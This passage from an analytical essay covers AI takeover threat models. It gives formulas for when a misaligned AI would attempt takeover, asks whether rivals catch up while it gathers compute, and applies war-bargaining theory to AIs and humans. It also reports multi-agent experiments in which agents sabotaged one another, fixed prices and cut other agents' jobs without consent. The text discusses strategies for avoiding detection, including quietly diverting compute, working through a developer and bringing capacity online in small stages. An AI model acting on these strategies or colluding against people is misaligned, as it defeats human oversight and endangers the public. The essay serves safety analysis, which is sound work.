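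If the four quantities are on the same scale, the framework gives a minimum chance of success below which the AI should not try:

minimum chance = (satisfaction + failure aversion) / (ambition − inhibition + failure aversion)

Suppose ambition minus inhibition is 100. If satisfaction and failure aversion are both zero, the minimum chance of success the AI will accept is zero, so it will try any plan. If satisfaction is 10 and failure aversion is 20, the minimum is 30/120, or 25%, and the AI would reject the 20% plan in the laboratory example. If satisfaction rises to 40 and failure aversion stays at 20, the minimum becomes 50%.

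A good peaceful alternative to seizing power restrains an AI much less if the AI expects a rival to take over and destroy that alternative. If the other 19 AIs are all about to make their attempts, a peaceful option with a satisfaction of 40 has only a 1.4% chance of lasting, so it is worth about 0.6. The minimum chance of success the AI will accept then falls to about 17%, and it accepts the 20% plan after all.

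Whether an AI acts early depends partly on how good its peaceful options are. In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett argued that violent takeover has drawbacks, which an AI would have to weigh against lawful ways of gaining influence. It could trade, seek legal rights or argue openly for its goals, and its arguments might survive even if its developer deleted it. An AI that cares mainly about its own well-being, or about a near-term cause such as animal welfare, might get most of what it wants this way. The pessimistic reply is that a misaligned AI would share so few of humanity's values that it would get almost no satisfaction from life under human control. Only inhibition and the fear of failure would then hold it back.

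Saklakov calculates how large a deterrent would have to be. The patient AI in his model discounts future reward by 1% per step and faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. It would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to free itself, about half the total it could earn if nobody ever shut it down. If the discount and the shutdown risk are each 10%, the limit falls to about 3.7 steps. A moderate penalty would therefore deter the second AI but hardly affect the patient one, which is also more likely to spend years gathering resources.

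All of this matters less for an AI that can already take over easily. Carlsmith points out that such an AI hardly needs to consider failure, and with many routes available it can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. Even a slight preference for being in charge would then be enough for it to try. An AI that is still waiting for turbines and chips can't take over that easily. While these delays last, developers can still influence its choice by making an attempt less likely to work or by making the alternative to takeover better.

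## Do rivals catch up while an AI gathers resources?

If an AI has to wait two years for turbines and chips, its rivals have that time to catch up, though they may be waiting for the same turbines. Whether they catch up depends on how far behind they start, how quickly the leader's discoveries reach them, and how much the delays slow each side.

### Why a short lead might be enough

Many people who expect AI to progress gradually also expect that no single developer will get a decisive strategic advantage. They think discoveries will spread through trade and theft, so several developers will always be close behind the leader. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one developer could still get such an advantage in a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.

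He argues from military history that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, three years should be enough when everything moves ten times faster, and 0.3 years (just under four months) when it moves 100 times faster. Leads of that size are fairly common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

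Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how a project could keep such a lead without discovering more than everyone else combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. It can use everything public plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Its advantage grows faster if discoveries help it make more of them. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a soft takeoff would give one project or AI the ability to dominate the world.

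The historical step of the argument is hard to check, because no country has ever held a 30-year lead over all the others. Kokotajlo attributes this to technology leaking out of whole economies. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. A single company has fewer secrets to guard, and in a soft takeoff it would have to guard them for only a few years.

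### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later decided that his argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks. The other is the clock-time lead, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position.

Suppose the leader has 100 hoarded ideas and the follower has 10, so the lead is 90 ideas. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, it needs 90/30 = 3 years to reach the leader's current level. If research speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 300 ideas a year, it needs only 0.3 years, or about four months. The leader's lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths, even though it still has all its ideas.

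On Kokotajlo's assumptions, the lead that a project needs for world domination also shrinks as research speeds up. The table compares the two.

| Ideas gained per year | Time that a 90-idea lead is worth | Lead needed to dominate | The same lead in ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 years | 30 years | 900 |
| 300 | about 4 months | 3 years | 900 |
| 3,000 | 11 days | about 4 months | 900 |

In every row, the leader has a tenth of the ideas it needs, so faster research alone brings it no closer to a decisive strategic advantage. The 2019 argument in effect compared a three-year lead from the top row with the three years needed in the middle row. To keep a three-year lead while research speeds up tenfold, the leader would have to increase its hoard from 90 ideas to 900. Kokotajlo considers that almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

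Whether a leader could do this depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If both accelerate at three metres per second squared, the first car is about 32 metres ahead five seconds after it starts and 77 metres ahead after ten.

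Now suppose that 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from a strong wind, representing published research, that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the gap in time becomes much shorter. For example, if both projects get 270 public ideas a year, and the leader adds 30 of its own while the follower adds 20, a lead of 90 ideas grows to 120 after three years. But the follower is gaining 290 ideas a year, so it is only five months behind.

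With the correction, one project could still become dominant, but whether it does depends on its share of the world's research. Kokotajlo guesses that in a takeoff lasting several years, starting with 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough.

### Do secrets get out faster when research speeds up?

One reply to Kokotajlo's review was that leaks, theft and spying might not speed up as much as research does. They depend largely on people, who would still change jobs, gossip and take bribes at about the same rate. If a secret takes a year to get out however fast research is moving, a faster project has more secrets at any given moment. In the simplest case:

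clock-time lead = share of the leader's progress made in secret × time until a secret gets out

Suppose the leader gains 300 ideas a year, makes 30% of them in secret and keeps each secret for a year. It then has 90 secrets at any moment. The follower gains 300 ideas a year from publications and leaks, so it is 0.3 years behind. At 3,000 ideas a year, the leader would have 900 secrets and the follower would still be 0.3 years behind. According to the table, a 0.3-year lead is enough to dominate at 3,000 ideas a year, but is only a tenth of the lead needed at 300. If the leader made only 10% of its ideas in secret, its lead would be about five weeks at any speed.

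Kokotajlo agrees that slow leaks would help the leader, but he is unsure whether they would outweigh the automatic shrinking of its lead. He still thinks a decisive strategic advantage is more likely this time than in past accelerations.

The formula leaves out rediscovery, in which a rival finds the same idea independently. This will probably happen sooner when all research is faster. Some leaks also seem to be speeding up. For example, a rival can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, without a spy if the stronger model is on sale. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

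Hacking is getting cheaper too. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A thief would need more than a browser flaw to steal a laboratory's secrets, but AI has at least made it faster to exploit such flaws.

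Companies can also choose to share less. @IT reports that the typical delay between announcing a model and publishing it for download has grown, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial concerns. Meta published Llama 2 the same day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1.

### Delays that everyone shares and delays that only one AI faces

Suppose an AI has twice as much compute as its nearest rival, and both double their compute every six months, as in Gan's calibration. The rival is then six months behind. If a turbine shortage stops both from expanding for nine months, the AI still has twice as much compute when the shortage ends. But the rival needs 15 months from the start of the shortage to reach the level the AI had at that point, because it waits nine months and then takes six to double. A delay that slows everyone equally therefore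 leaves their ranks unchanged and lengthens the leader's lead in time.

If the same nine-month delay affects only the AI, the rival has as much compute as the AI after six months and about 1.4 times as much after nine. People may gain time to respond whether or not the delay also affects rivals, but rivals catch up only if it doesn't.

Few delays affect everyone equally. A company that ordered its turbines early or can outbid others has a shorter wait. Other delays depend on location. In November 2026, US voters passed about 38 of 44 proposed limits on AI data centres, and 87% of voters in Perry, Ohio, chose to make subsidised data centre campuses post bonds, according to *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout* (Linford, 2026). Limits like these affect everyone building in the same place, but not a developer building in China.

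Identity checks slow an AI without legal standing, which risks exposure each time it finds someone to act for it. They don't slow rival developers, who pass them easily. The checks therefore lower the AI's rank relative to its rivals, which makes them the most useful type of friction for anyone who wants rivals to limit a misaligned AI.

An AI working through its developer or another company can escape these checks. The company already has accounts, suppliers and a credit history, and its orders for more chips look like ordinary growth. The AI faces only the delays that the company's competitors also face, so it keeps its place among rivals. But it also comes to depend on the company. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, the White House used export controls in June 2026 to temporarily shut down Anthropic's two most advanced models. A misaligned AI that relied on such a company could lose access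 to its resources while rivals elsewhere carried on.

### How far apart are developers now?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI systems into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A gap in points can therefore be converted to months:

months behind = points behind ÷ 14 × 12

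Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in that data, 162.48. Kimi K3 scored 157.33, which is 5.15 points lower, so the formula gives a lag of 5.15 ÷ 14 × 12 = 4.4 months. The dates give the same lag. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to pass Kimi K3's score, on 5 March 2026, and Kimi K3 came out 133 days (4.4 months) later.

| Developer | Best released model in the September data | Score | Months behind the leader |
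|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | less than 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |

These positions change quickly. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026. A rival that started at its latest public score and improved at the average rate would need 4.3 months to close that gap. But OpenAI already had a better model almost ready, and on 17 November Epoch reported that the new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

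Google's position changed too. It was about five months behind in the September data. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the model Fable 5.2 had to overtake on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

The index also contains a real example of Kokotajlo's correction. Until the release of the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score rose by six points a year, so a five-point lead amounted to ten months, compared with 4.3 months now. GPT-4 held the record for nearly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The record has since changed hands between laboratories 12 times, by Globaia's count. If progress became ten times faster than it is now and the leader stayed five points ahead, its lead would amount to 13 days.

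### Models that anyone can download

Rivals include people who don't develop AI but download open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be almost seven months, so converting points to months gives only a rough estimate.

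The engineer Sebastian Raschka avoids the conversion by comparing dates. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between its release and the first time a closed model scored as well. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary of his December 2026 analysis, most major open-weight models were two to six months behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Raschka uses a different index from Epoch, which may explain why his figure for Kimi K3 is more than a month shorter than Epoch's.

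The gap also depends on the skill. On Epoch AI's tests, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities and about seven months behind in reasoning about furniture assembly. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. 4o4 AI reports that the newsletter writer Nathan Lambert also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

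Lambert was still surprised that closed developers had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute they have. Their limited lead is what we would expect from Kokotajlo's wind if most useful ideas reach everyone. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert says closed developers might pull away in one area, training models continuously on feedback from their users. Followers could not copy this from published papers, and a leader with more users would get more feedback.

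By other estimates, the gap may be closing. Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. It also calculated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about a year, though small errors in either rate would change that date considerably.

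A rival that has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. On one index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. A rival can download a model in hours but may wait years for the computing capacity to run many copies of it, so the gap in usable capability is probably larger than four months for most people who could respond to a misaligned AI.

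### Why a developer's lead is not the AI's lead

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Developers also have unreleased models, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. The real gap between two developers could therefore be larger or smaller than the public one. A misaligned AI might be unreleased, and its rivals would then not know how far behind they were.

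An AI acting alone could have less compute than rival developers even when its own developer leads them, so even an exact figure for the gap between developers would not measure the AI's lead. Suppose an AI secretly diverts 5% of its developer's compute. If the developer's compute doubles every six months, the AI has as much as the developer had in total about 26 months earlier. A rival four months behind the developer would have far more compute than the AI.

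An AI that has copied itself onto outside machines can also fall behind, because its copies don't benefit from the developer's later training runs. In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind 29 days later, on 3 December. If the best models gain 14 points a year, a copy that never improved would be 28 points behind them after the 24 months in the running example. That is about the gap between a Claude model from October 2024 and Claude Fable 5. To keep up, the AI would have to train better versions of itself, which takes the compute it is still waiting for and could produce a successor with different goals.

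An AI that quietly steers its developer's own research is in a much stronger position, because it could keep the developer's entire lead and would face only the delays that other developers face. On current figures, rivals would match its starting ability about four to six months into the 24 months, but they would remain behind it if it kept improving at the same rate. They would then be close enough to matter, though they might not use their strength against the AI.

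## Would rivals oppose the leading AI, bargain with it or join it?

Rivals a few months behind a leading AI could oppose it, bargain with it or join it. If they oppose it, the leader's hazard rate rises even if no human has noticed that it is acquiring resources. If they join it, the leader becomes stronger and probably harder to detect. A bargain between the AIs could help or harm people, depending largely on whether people are included in it.

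### Attack or wait

Suppose two misaligned AIs, A and B, are gathering resources. If both keep waiting, they will eventually be able to defeat humanity together, and each will then have an even chance of defeating the other. If one attacks first, it gains an advantage, perhaps by taking over the other's computers. The table gives invented percentages for each AI's chance of ending up in control, with A's chance first.

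| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. B faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one described earlier, so both attack, and each has a 20% chance of control instead of the 50% it would have if both waited.

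The remaining probability in each case is the chance that neither AI takes control, which is 60% if both attack, 39% if only one does and zero if both wait. By these numbers, people are safest when both attack, although the table leaves out the damage from the fighting.

The truce fails because attacking a waiting partner earns 51 points, just one more than the 50 from mutual waiting. Any penalty above one point for such an attack would make mutual waiting stable, because neither AI would gain by breaking a truce that the other was keeping. With a two-point penalty, for example, the attacker would get 49. But mutual attack would be stable too, because an AI that expects an attack does better by attacking. With the two-point penalty, A should wait only if it is at least 91% sure that B will. An 11-point penalty would lower that figure to 50%.

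A third AI could impose the penalty, but it might prefer to see both others destroyed. Humans could impose it without meaning to, because an attack on another AI's servers would probably attract investigators, who might discover the attacker. Human vigilance could therefore help keep the peace between two AIs that are both waiting to take over.

An AI can also oppose a rival by reporting it. If its plan depends on people trusting it, exposing another AI's purchases would weaken a competitor and earn some of that trust. Reporting would help people more than other kinds of opposition because it could shorten the recognition lag. In the 24-month example, a tip-off that cut this lag from five months to three would let the authorities finish responding one month early instead of one month late.

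If there were more than two AIs, the others might combine against whichever came closest to taking over, then against the next one. Or they might expect the front-runner to win and try to join it. The table doesn't show which they would do, because it leaves out any agreement to share the gains.

### What a bargain has to offer

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines such agreements using the bargaining model of war, which the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell helped to develop. The model tries to explain why two sides go to war even though war destroys some of what they are fighting over, and both could do better by agreeing on a division that reflects their strength. The same reasoning applies whether the two sides are states, an AI and humanity, or two AIs.

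Suppose A and B dispute a pot of resources worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the pot. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Both prefer a deal to war if A's share lies between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If A has a 30% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 24% of the pot to A and 56% to B. Any deal that gives A between 24% and 44% is better for both than fighting. That range is 20 percentage points wide, equal to the share that war would destroy.

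An AI that could win a conflict with almost no losses has little to gain from a deal. For this reason, Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, and notes that nobody needs a theory of bargaining to explain why people step on anthills. An AI that acquires resources slowly stays longer in the range of power where the bargaining model applies.

A deal can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 60%, B puts A's chance at 30%, and d is still 20%. A will accept no less than 48% of the pot, and B will accept no less than 56%. These add up to 104%, so no division satisfies both.

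Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between AIs and humans. The two have never fought a war, an AI's test scores do not show how likely it would be to win one, and many people may assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent. Each side would also have a reason to bluff. States have a similar problem when they assess one another's AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two AIs might estimate each other's strength more accurately, especially if they were copies of the same model, but an AI would find it as hard as anyone else to assess a rival that kept its best system secret.

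### When one side is falling behind

Even if both sides agree about who would win today, a bargain may not last. An AI that expects to double its compute can promise to keep sharing resources, but nothing binds it to that promise, and once it is stronger it can demand better terms. The side falling behind can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

Goldstein describes this with two rounds of bargaining. War in the first round settles both, while peace lets the balance of power shift before the second. Let p₁ be the declining side's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance later, and let W be how much the future is worth to it compared with the present. Fighting now is worth p₁(1 − d)(1 + W) to that side.

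If it makes peace, the most it can get now is the whole pot, 1. Later, the rising side need only match what a war would then be worth, which is W × p₂(1 − d). The declining side therefore prefers to fight if

W(p₁ − p₂)(1 − d) > 1 − p₁(1 − d)

The declining side loses future benefits if it lets its position weaken. If that loss is larger than the most the rising side can offer it today beyond what it would get from a war today, no concession is big enough to keep the peace.

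Suppose the declining side has an 80% chance of winning a war now, war destroys 10% of the pot, and the future is worth as much as the present. If its chance will fall to 30%, it loses 0.45 of the pot by waiting. The largest possible compensation is 0.28, so it fights. If its chance will fall only to 60%, it loses 0.18 by waiting, and a deal is possible.

Historians have used this logic to explain several conflicts. Some argue that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. An AI's half-built data centre would be a similar target, because opponents could see it being built before the AI could use it.

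The leading AI can be the side that is losing ground. If its rivals expand while it waits for turbines, its odds of winning fall and it has the stronger reason to fight. The same pressure can make an AI act early.

Some disputes are especially hard to settle because the thing in dispute is a source of power. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, high ground that would give a military advantage to whichever country held it. Compute is also a source of power, so an AI that gave a rival a tenth of its chips to keep the peace would make that rival stronger in the next negotiation. Disputes over an AI's right to improve itself or a human's right to switch it off are hard to settle for the same reason.

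### Why others may tolerate slow growth

A slower shift gives the declining side less reason to fight at any particular moment. We can see how much speed matters by treating each round as a year and assuming that all later years together are worth five times the current one, so W is 5. We also assume that the declining side's chance of winning falls steadily from 80% to 30% and that war still destroys 10% of what is at stake.

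| Time taken to fall from 80% to 30% | Fall in the first year | Loss from waiting a year | Most the other side can offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25 points | 1.13 | 0.28 | Fight |
| 5 years | 10 points | 0.45 | 0.28 | Fight |
| 10 years | 5 points | 0.23 | 0.28 | A deal is possible |

In the bottom row, a deal remains possible in every later year because the weaker side gets less from fighting, so the stronger side can more easily offer it something better. After ten years the weaker side's chance of winning has dropped by 50 percentage points, but in every year the best available deal was at least as good for it as fighting. Friction that slows an AI down could therefore remove the weaker side's reason to stop it, and everyone might reasonably choose not to respond despite having longer to do so.

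To keep this peace, the AI would have to make waiting worthwhile for the other side by conceding about 95% of what is at stake in the first year and still 54% in the tenth. An AI that sold useful work cheaply while it grew might be making roughly such concessions without formal negotiation. If it conceded nothing, others would have more reason to oppose it, provided they knew what it was doing.

The result also depends on how far ahead the other side looks. If it values later years at more than about six times the current one, it has reason to fight even the ten-year shift. An AI with the 10,000-year horizon considered earlier would fight over a fall of a few thousandths of a percentage point a year, unless it had reason to discount the future because of its own hazard rate. A company thinking about next year's profits is thus less likely to oppose slow accumulation than a patient rival AI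 is.

Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon showing that rational opponents may be able to keep avoiding war through bargaining if power shifts continuously. Goldstein lists Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 among the sudden shifts that made war more likely. A large data centre also adds power suddenly, contributing nothing for 18 months and then a great deal within weeks. Because of this delay, even steady investment can produce sudden jumps in power, and a rival would have most reason to act just before each site opened. An AI that wanted to avoid provoking anyone would bring its capacity online in small stages.

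Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on how fast they grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that advanced AI could help by monitoring agreements and making promises binding. If AIs could inspect one another's code to confirm that it contained a promise, they might solve the commitment problem among themselves well before they solved it with humans.

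### The case for lawful trade

Barnett's case for lawful trade over violent takeover depends on power being spread out. Unless one AI suddenly becomes stronger than everyone else combined, there could be a long period in which every AI has to live with people and with other AIs that want different things. An AI could get rich then by selling its labour, and the weaker humans became, the less reason it would have to accept the losses from fighting them.

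Barnett also thinks AIs would have a selfish reason to respect human property. If they seized the wealth of people who could no longer compete, they would set a precedent that stronger AIs might later use against them. Societies generally do not confiscate the savings of people over 80, partly because those who would take the money expect to grow old themselves. An AI that expects a newer model to overtake it is in a similar position.

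Critics have several replies:

- A misaligned AI might obey the law only until it could safely break it. Lawful trade would then be a way of accumulating resources rather than an alternative to taking over.
- Competition might keep AIs from getting rich. If a developer can train another AI to do the same work for less, the profits may go to the developer or its customers.
- Humans might eventually have nothing to sell. The materials in a city could then be worth more to AIs than the labour of the people living there, and weaker groups in history have often fared badly when they held something valuable, even if the stronger side was divided.

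Barnett responds to the last point that people could live on capital and pensions, as many retired people already do, as long as the AIs preferred to keep the legal system that protected those payments. That seems plausible while AIs need the same courts and contracts to deal with one another, but less so if they can write separate rules for themselves.

The argument also leaves open who ends up in control. If AIs lawfully came to own nearly everything, the response window could close, and humans might be much richer than they are today but still have little say over the long-term future. Some people would accept this outcome, while others would consider it about as bad as a violent takeover.

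### Paying an early AI to change sides

Redwood Research proposes a more specific bargain with misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over but could help prevent a takeover by a later model. The developer would donate money to a foundation set up to further the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and disclose what it knew about security flaws and secret signals between AIs. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its word.

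The early AI could ally with its successor or with humans. The successor may not exist yet and can't promise anything in advance. Humans can negotiate now, which Redwood Research considers a large advantage over the successor.

Whether the early AI should accept a deal can depend on how much it trusts humans to keep it. In an invented example, the AI has a 1% chance of gaining control of all future resources, which it values at 100, so its expected value without a deal is 1. Humans offer it 2% of those resources if they stay in control, and with its help they have an 80% chance of doing so. If the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that humans will keep their promise, the offer is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 2 = 1.12, and it should accept. If it thinks the chance is 60%, the offer is worth 0.96, and it should refuse.

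An AI has good reasons to doubt that humans will pay what they offer. Its developer controls its training and most of what it reads, so the offer could be a test, or the developer could have trained it to believe something false. The AI cannot own property in its own name, and a later management or government could take back the payment. A company may also lack the authority to promise a share of humanity's future resources.

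Humans also have reasons to doubt such deals. They can check a demonstration of sabotage immediately, but not a promise never to attempt a takeover. The AI may behave so differently from one task to the next that an agreement made in one conversation has no effect in others. If AI progresses very quickly, an AI may also become too powerful to want money almost as soon as it becomes useful enough to pay.

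The most workable deals are therefore probably small: the AI provides evidence that people can verify immediately, and in return it immediately gets something that nobody can take back. Such a deal could still be very valuable if the evidence revealed an accumulation of resources that nobody had noticed. Friction in acquiring physical resources helps, because an AI that must wait years for them stays weak enough to want a deal for longer.

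Besides costing money, paying the AI makes it stronger if it spends the payment on compute. A foundation that bought chips for the AI would shorten the delays that made the deal possible.

### Joining forces against humanity

Rival AIs might instead make a deal with one another that leaves humans out. They could share what they know, grow faster together and put off competing with each other until people could no longer interfere. In the payoff table, this is mutual waiting, the only outcome in which humanity has no chance.

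Critics of the trade argument think joining the leading AI is the natural choice for rivals. If several AIs together could take over, they could share everything among themselves, and it's not obvious why they would give humans a share. Barnett doubts that AIs would form a single bloc, since they may have no more in common with one another than with particular groups of people. For example, an AI that needed humans alive for its own purposes would have to stop a partner whose plan involved killing them.

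A group also has to coordinate. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of 20 faces one man with six bullets. The mob would win if everyone rushed him together, but it fails if nobody will go first. Goldstein suggests building AIs with varied designs, which might make it harder for them to act together.

Copies of one model could find it much easier to coordinate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch. In another test, three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs competed to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they had none, they still matched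 each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

The pricing test is a small example of rivals joining forces at the expense of people outside the group. But agents that think alike don't always cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which cut everyone's rewards.

### Rivals that check one another while people lose power

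People might lose control even if rivals oppose the leading AI and no AI ever dominates the rest. Carlsmith compares people's position with that of chimpanzees, which have very little power in a world that no single human or institution rules. His worry applies if most of the strongest AIs are seeking power in ways nobody intended and AIs drive most scientific and economic growth. Competition between the AIs could then continue indefinitely without returning any control to humans.

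In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that blocking an attempt at domination usually takes less time than achieving domination. A rival might also protect humans because their extinction would help its opponents more than itself. This makes extinction less likely than it would be under a single ruling AI.

The two positions are compatible because Wu's argument is mainly about whether humans survive, while Carlsmith is concerned with whether humans keep any power. Even in the dissertation's worst case, humans live on as slaves of competing AIs. A rival that blocks the leading AI for its own reasons can delay the leader's point of no return, but it may be accumulating resources too. If the rival is also misaligned, people will still have to deal with it after the first AI is stopped.

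Rival AIs are most useful to people when people still control at least some of them. A well-aligned AI six months behind the leader could monitor it, help trace its purchases and strengthen the systems it might attack. A misaligned AI might do the same, but only while doing so suited its plans.

### How AI agents behave around one another

Experiments offer limited evidence on whether today's AIs oppose, bargain with or ignore one another. In the most direct test of conflict, Anthropic placed three copies of a model on a shared project and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. The copies soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own.

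Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials with each model, and how these conflicts ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, the newest model tested, 98% of trials ended in a truce. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or were never settled. In many truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained what had gone wrong and asked for a human to step in. However, some Mythos agents shut out their competitors before making peace, so the more capable agents were not simply more peaceful.

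These agents were carrying out conflicting orders from people, so a truce was good for everyone involved. AIs with conflicting goals of their own might not call for a human.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied milder conflicts in which each agent served a different user. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group bookings and a queue for merging code. It tested up to five models and compared teams of agents with a single coordinator acting for everyone. The teams did worse in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

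Larger teams were also more passive. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The number of active opponents might therefore grow more slowly than the number of rivals.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Trials with such interference usually scored higher than trials of the same scenario without it. These results show that some models will act against another AI, but they are little evidence of whether models would do so to protect people, because the agents were competing for computing time and not responding to misconduct.

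The clinic tests are more relevant to detection. Teams of agents had to book appointments for urgent patients, and in some scenarios the facts about each patient arrived over several calls. In those scenarios, when Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, so knowing about the problem wasn't enough to make the team solve it. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to act on what they heard, finish each booking before ending the call, and follow a stricter rule about booking urgent patients, Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%.

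Agents that share a goal can fail in a similar way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and nine-agent teams to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

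The main cause appeared to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, about three points, so more capable models did not reliably make teams safer or less safe.

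Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the team's manager write down the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and each team was made up of copies of one model with the same goals. Real rivals might watch one another more closely because they have something to lose. Still, the results count against assuming that AIs will police one another just because they are in a position to. A developer that wants one AI to watch another should explicitly assign it that job and give it a way to stop what it finds.

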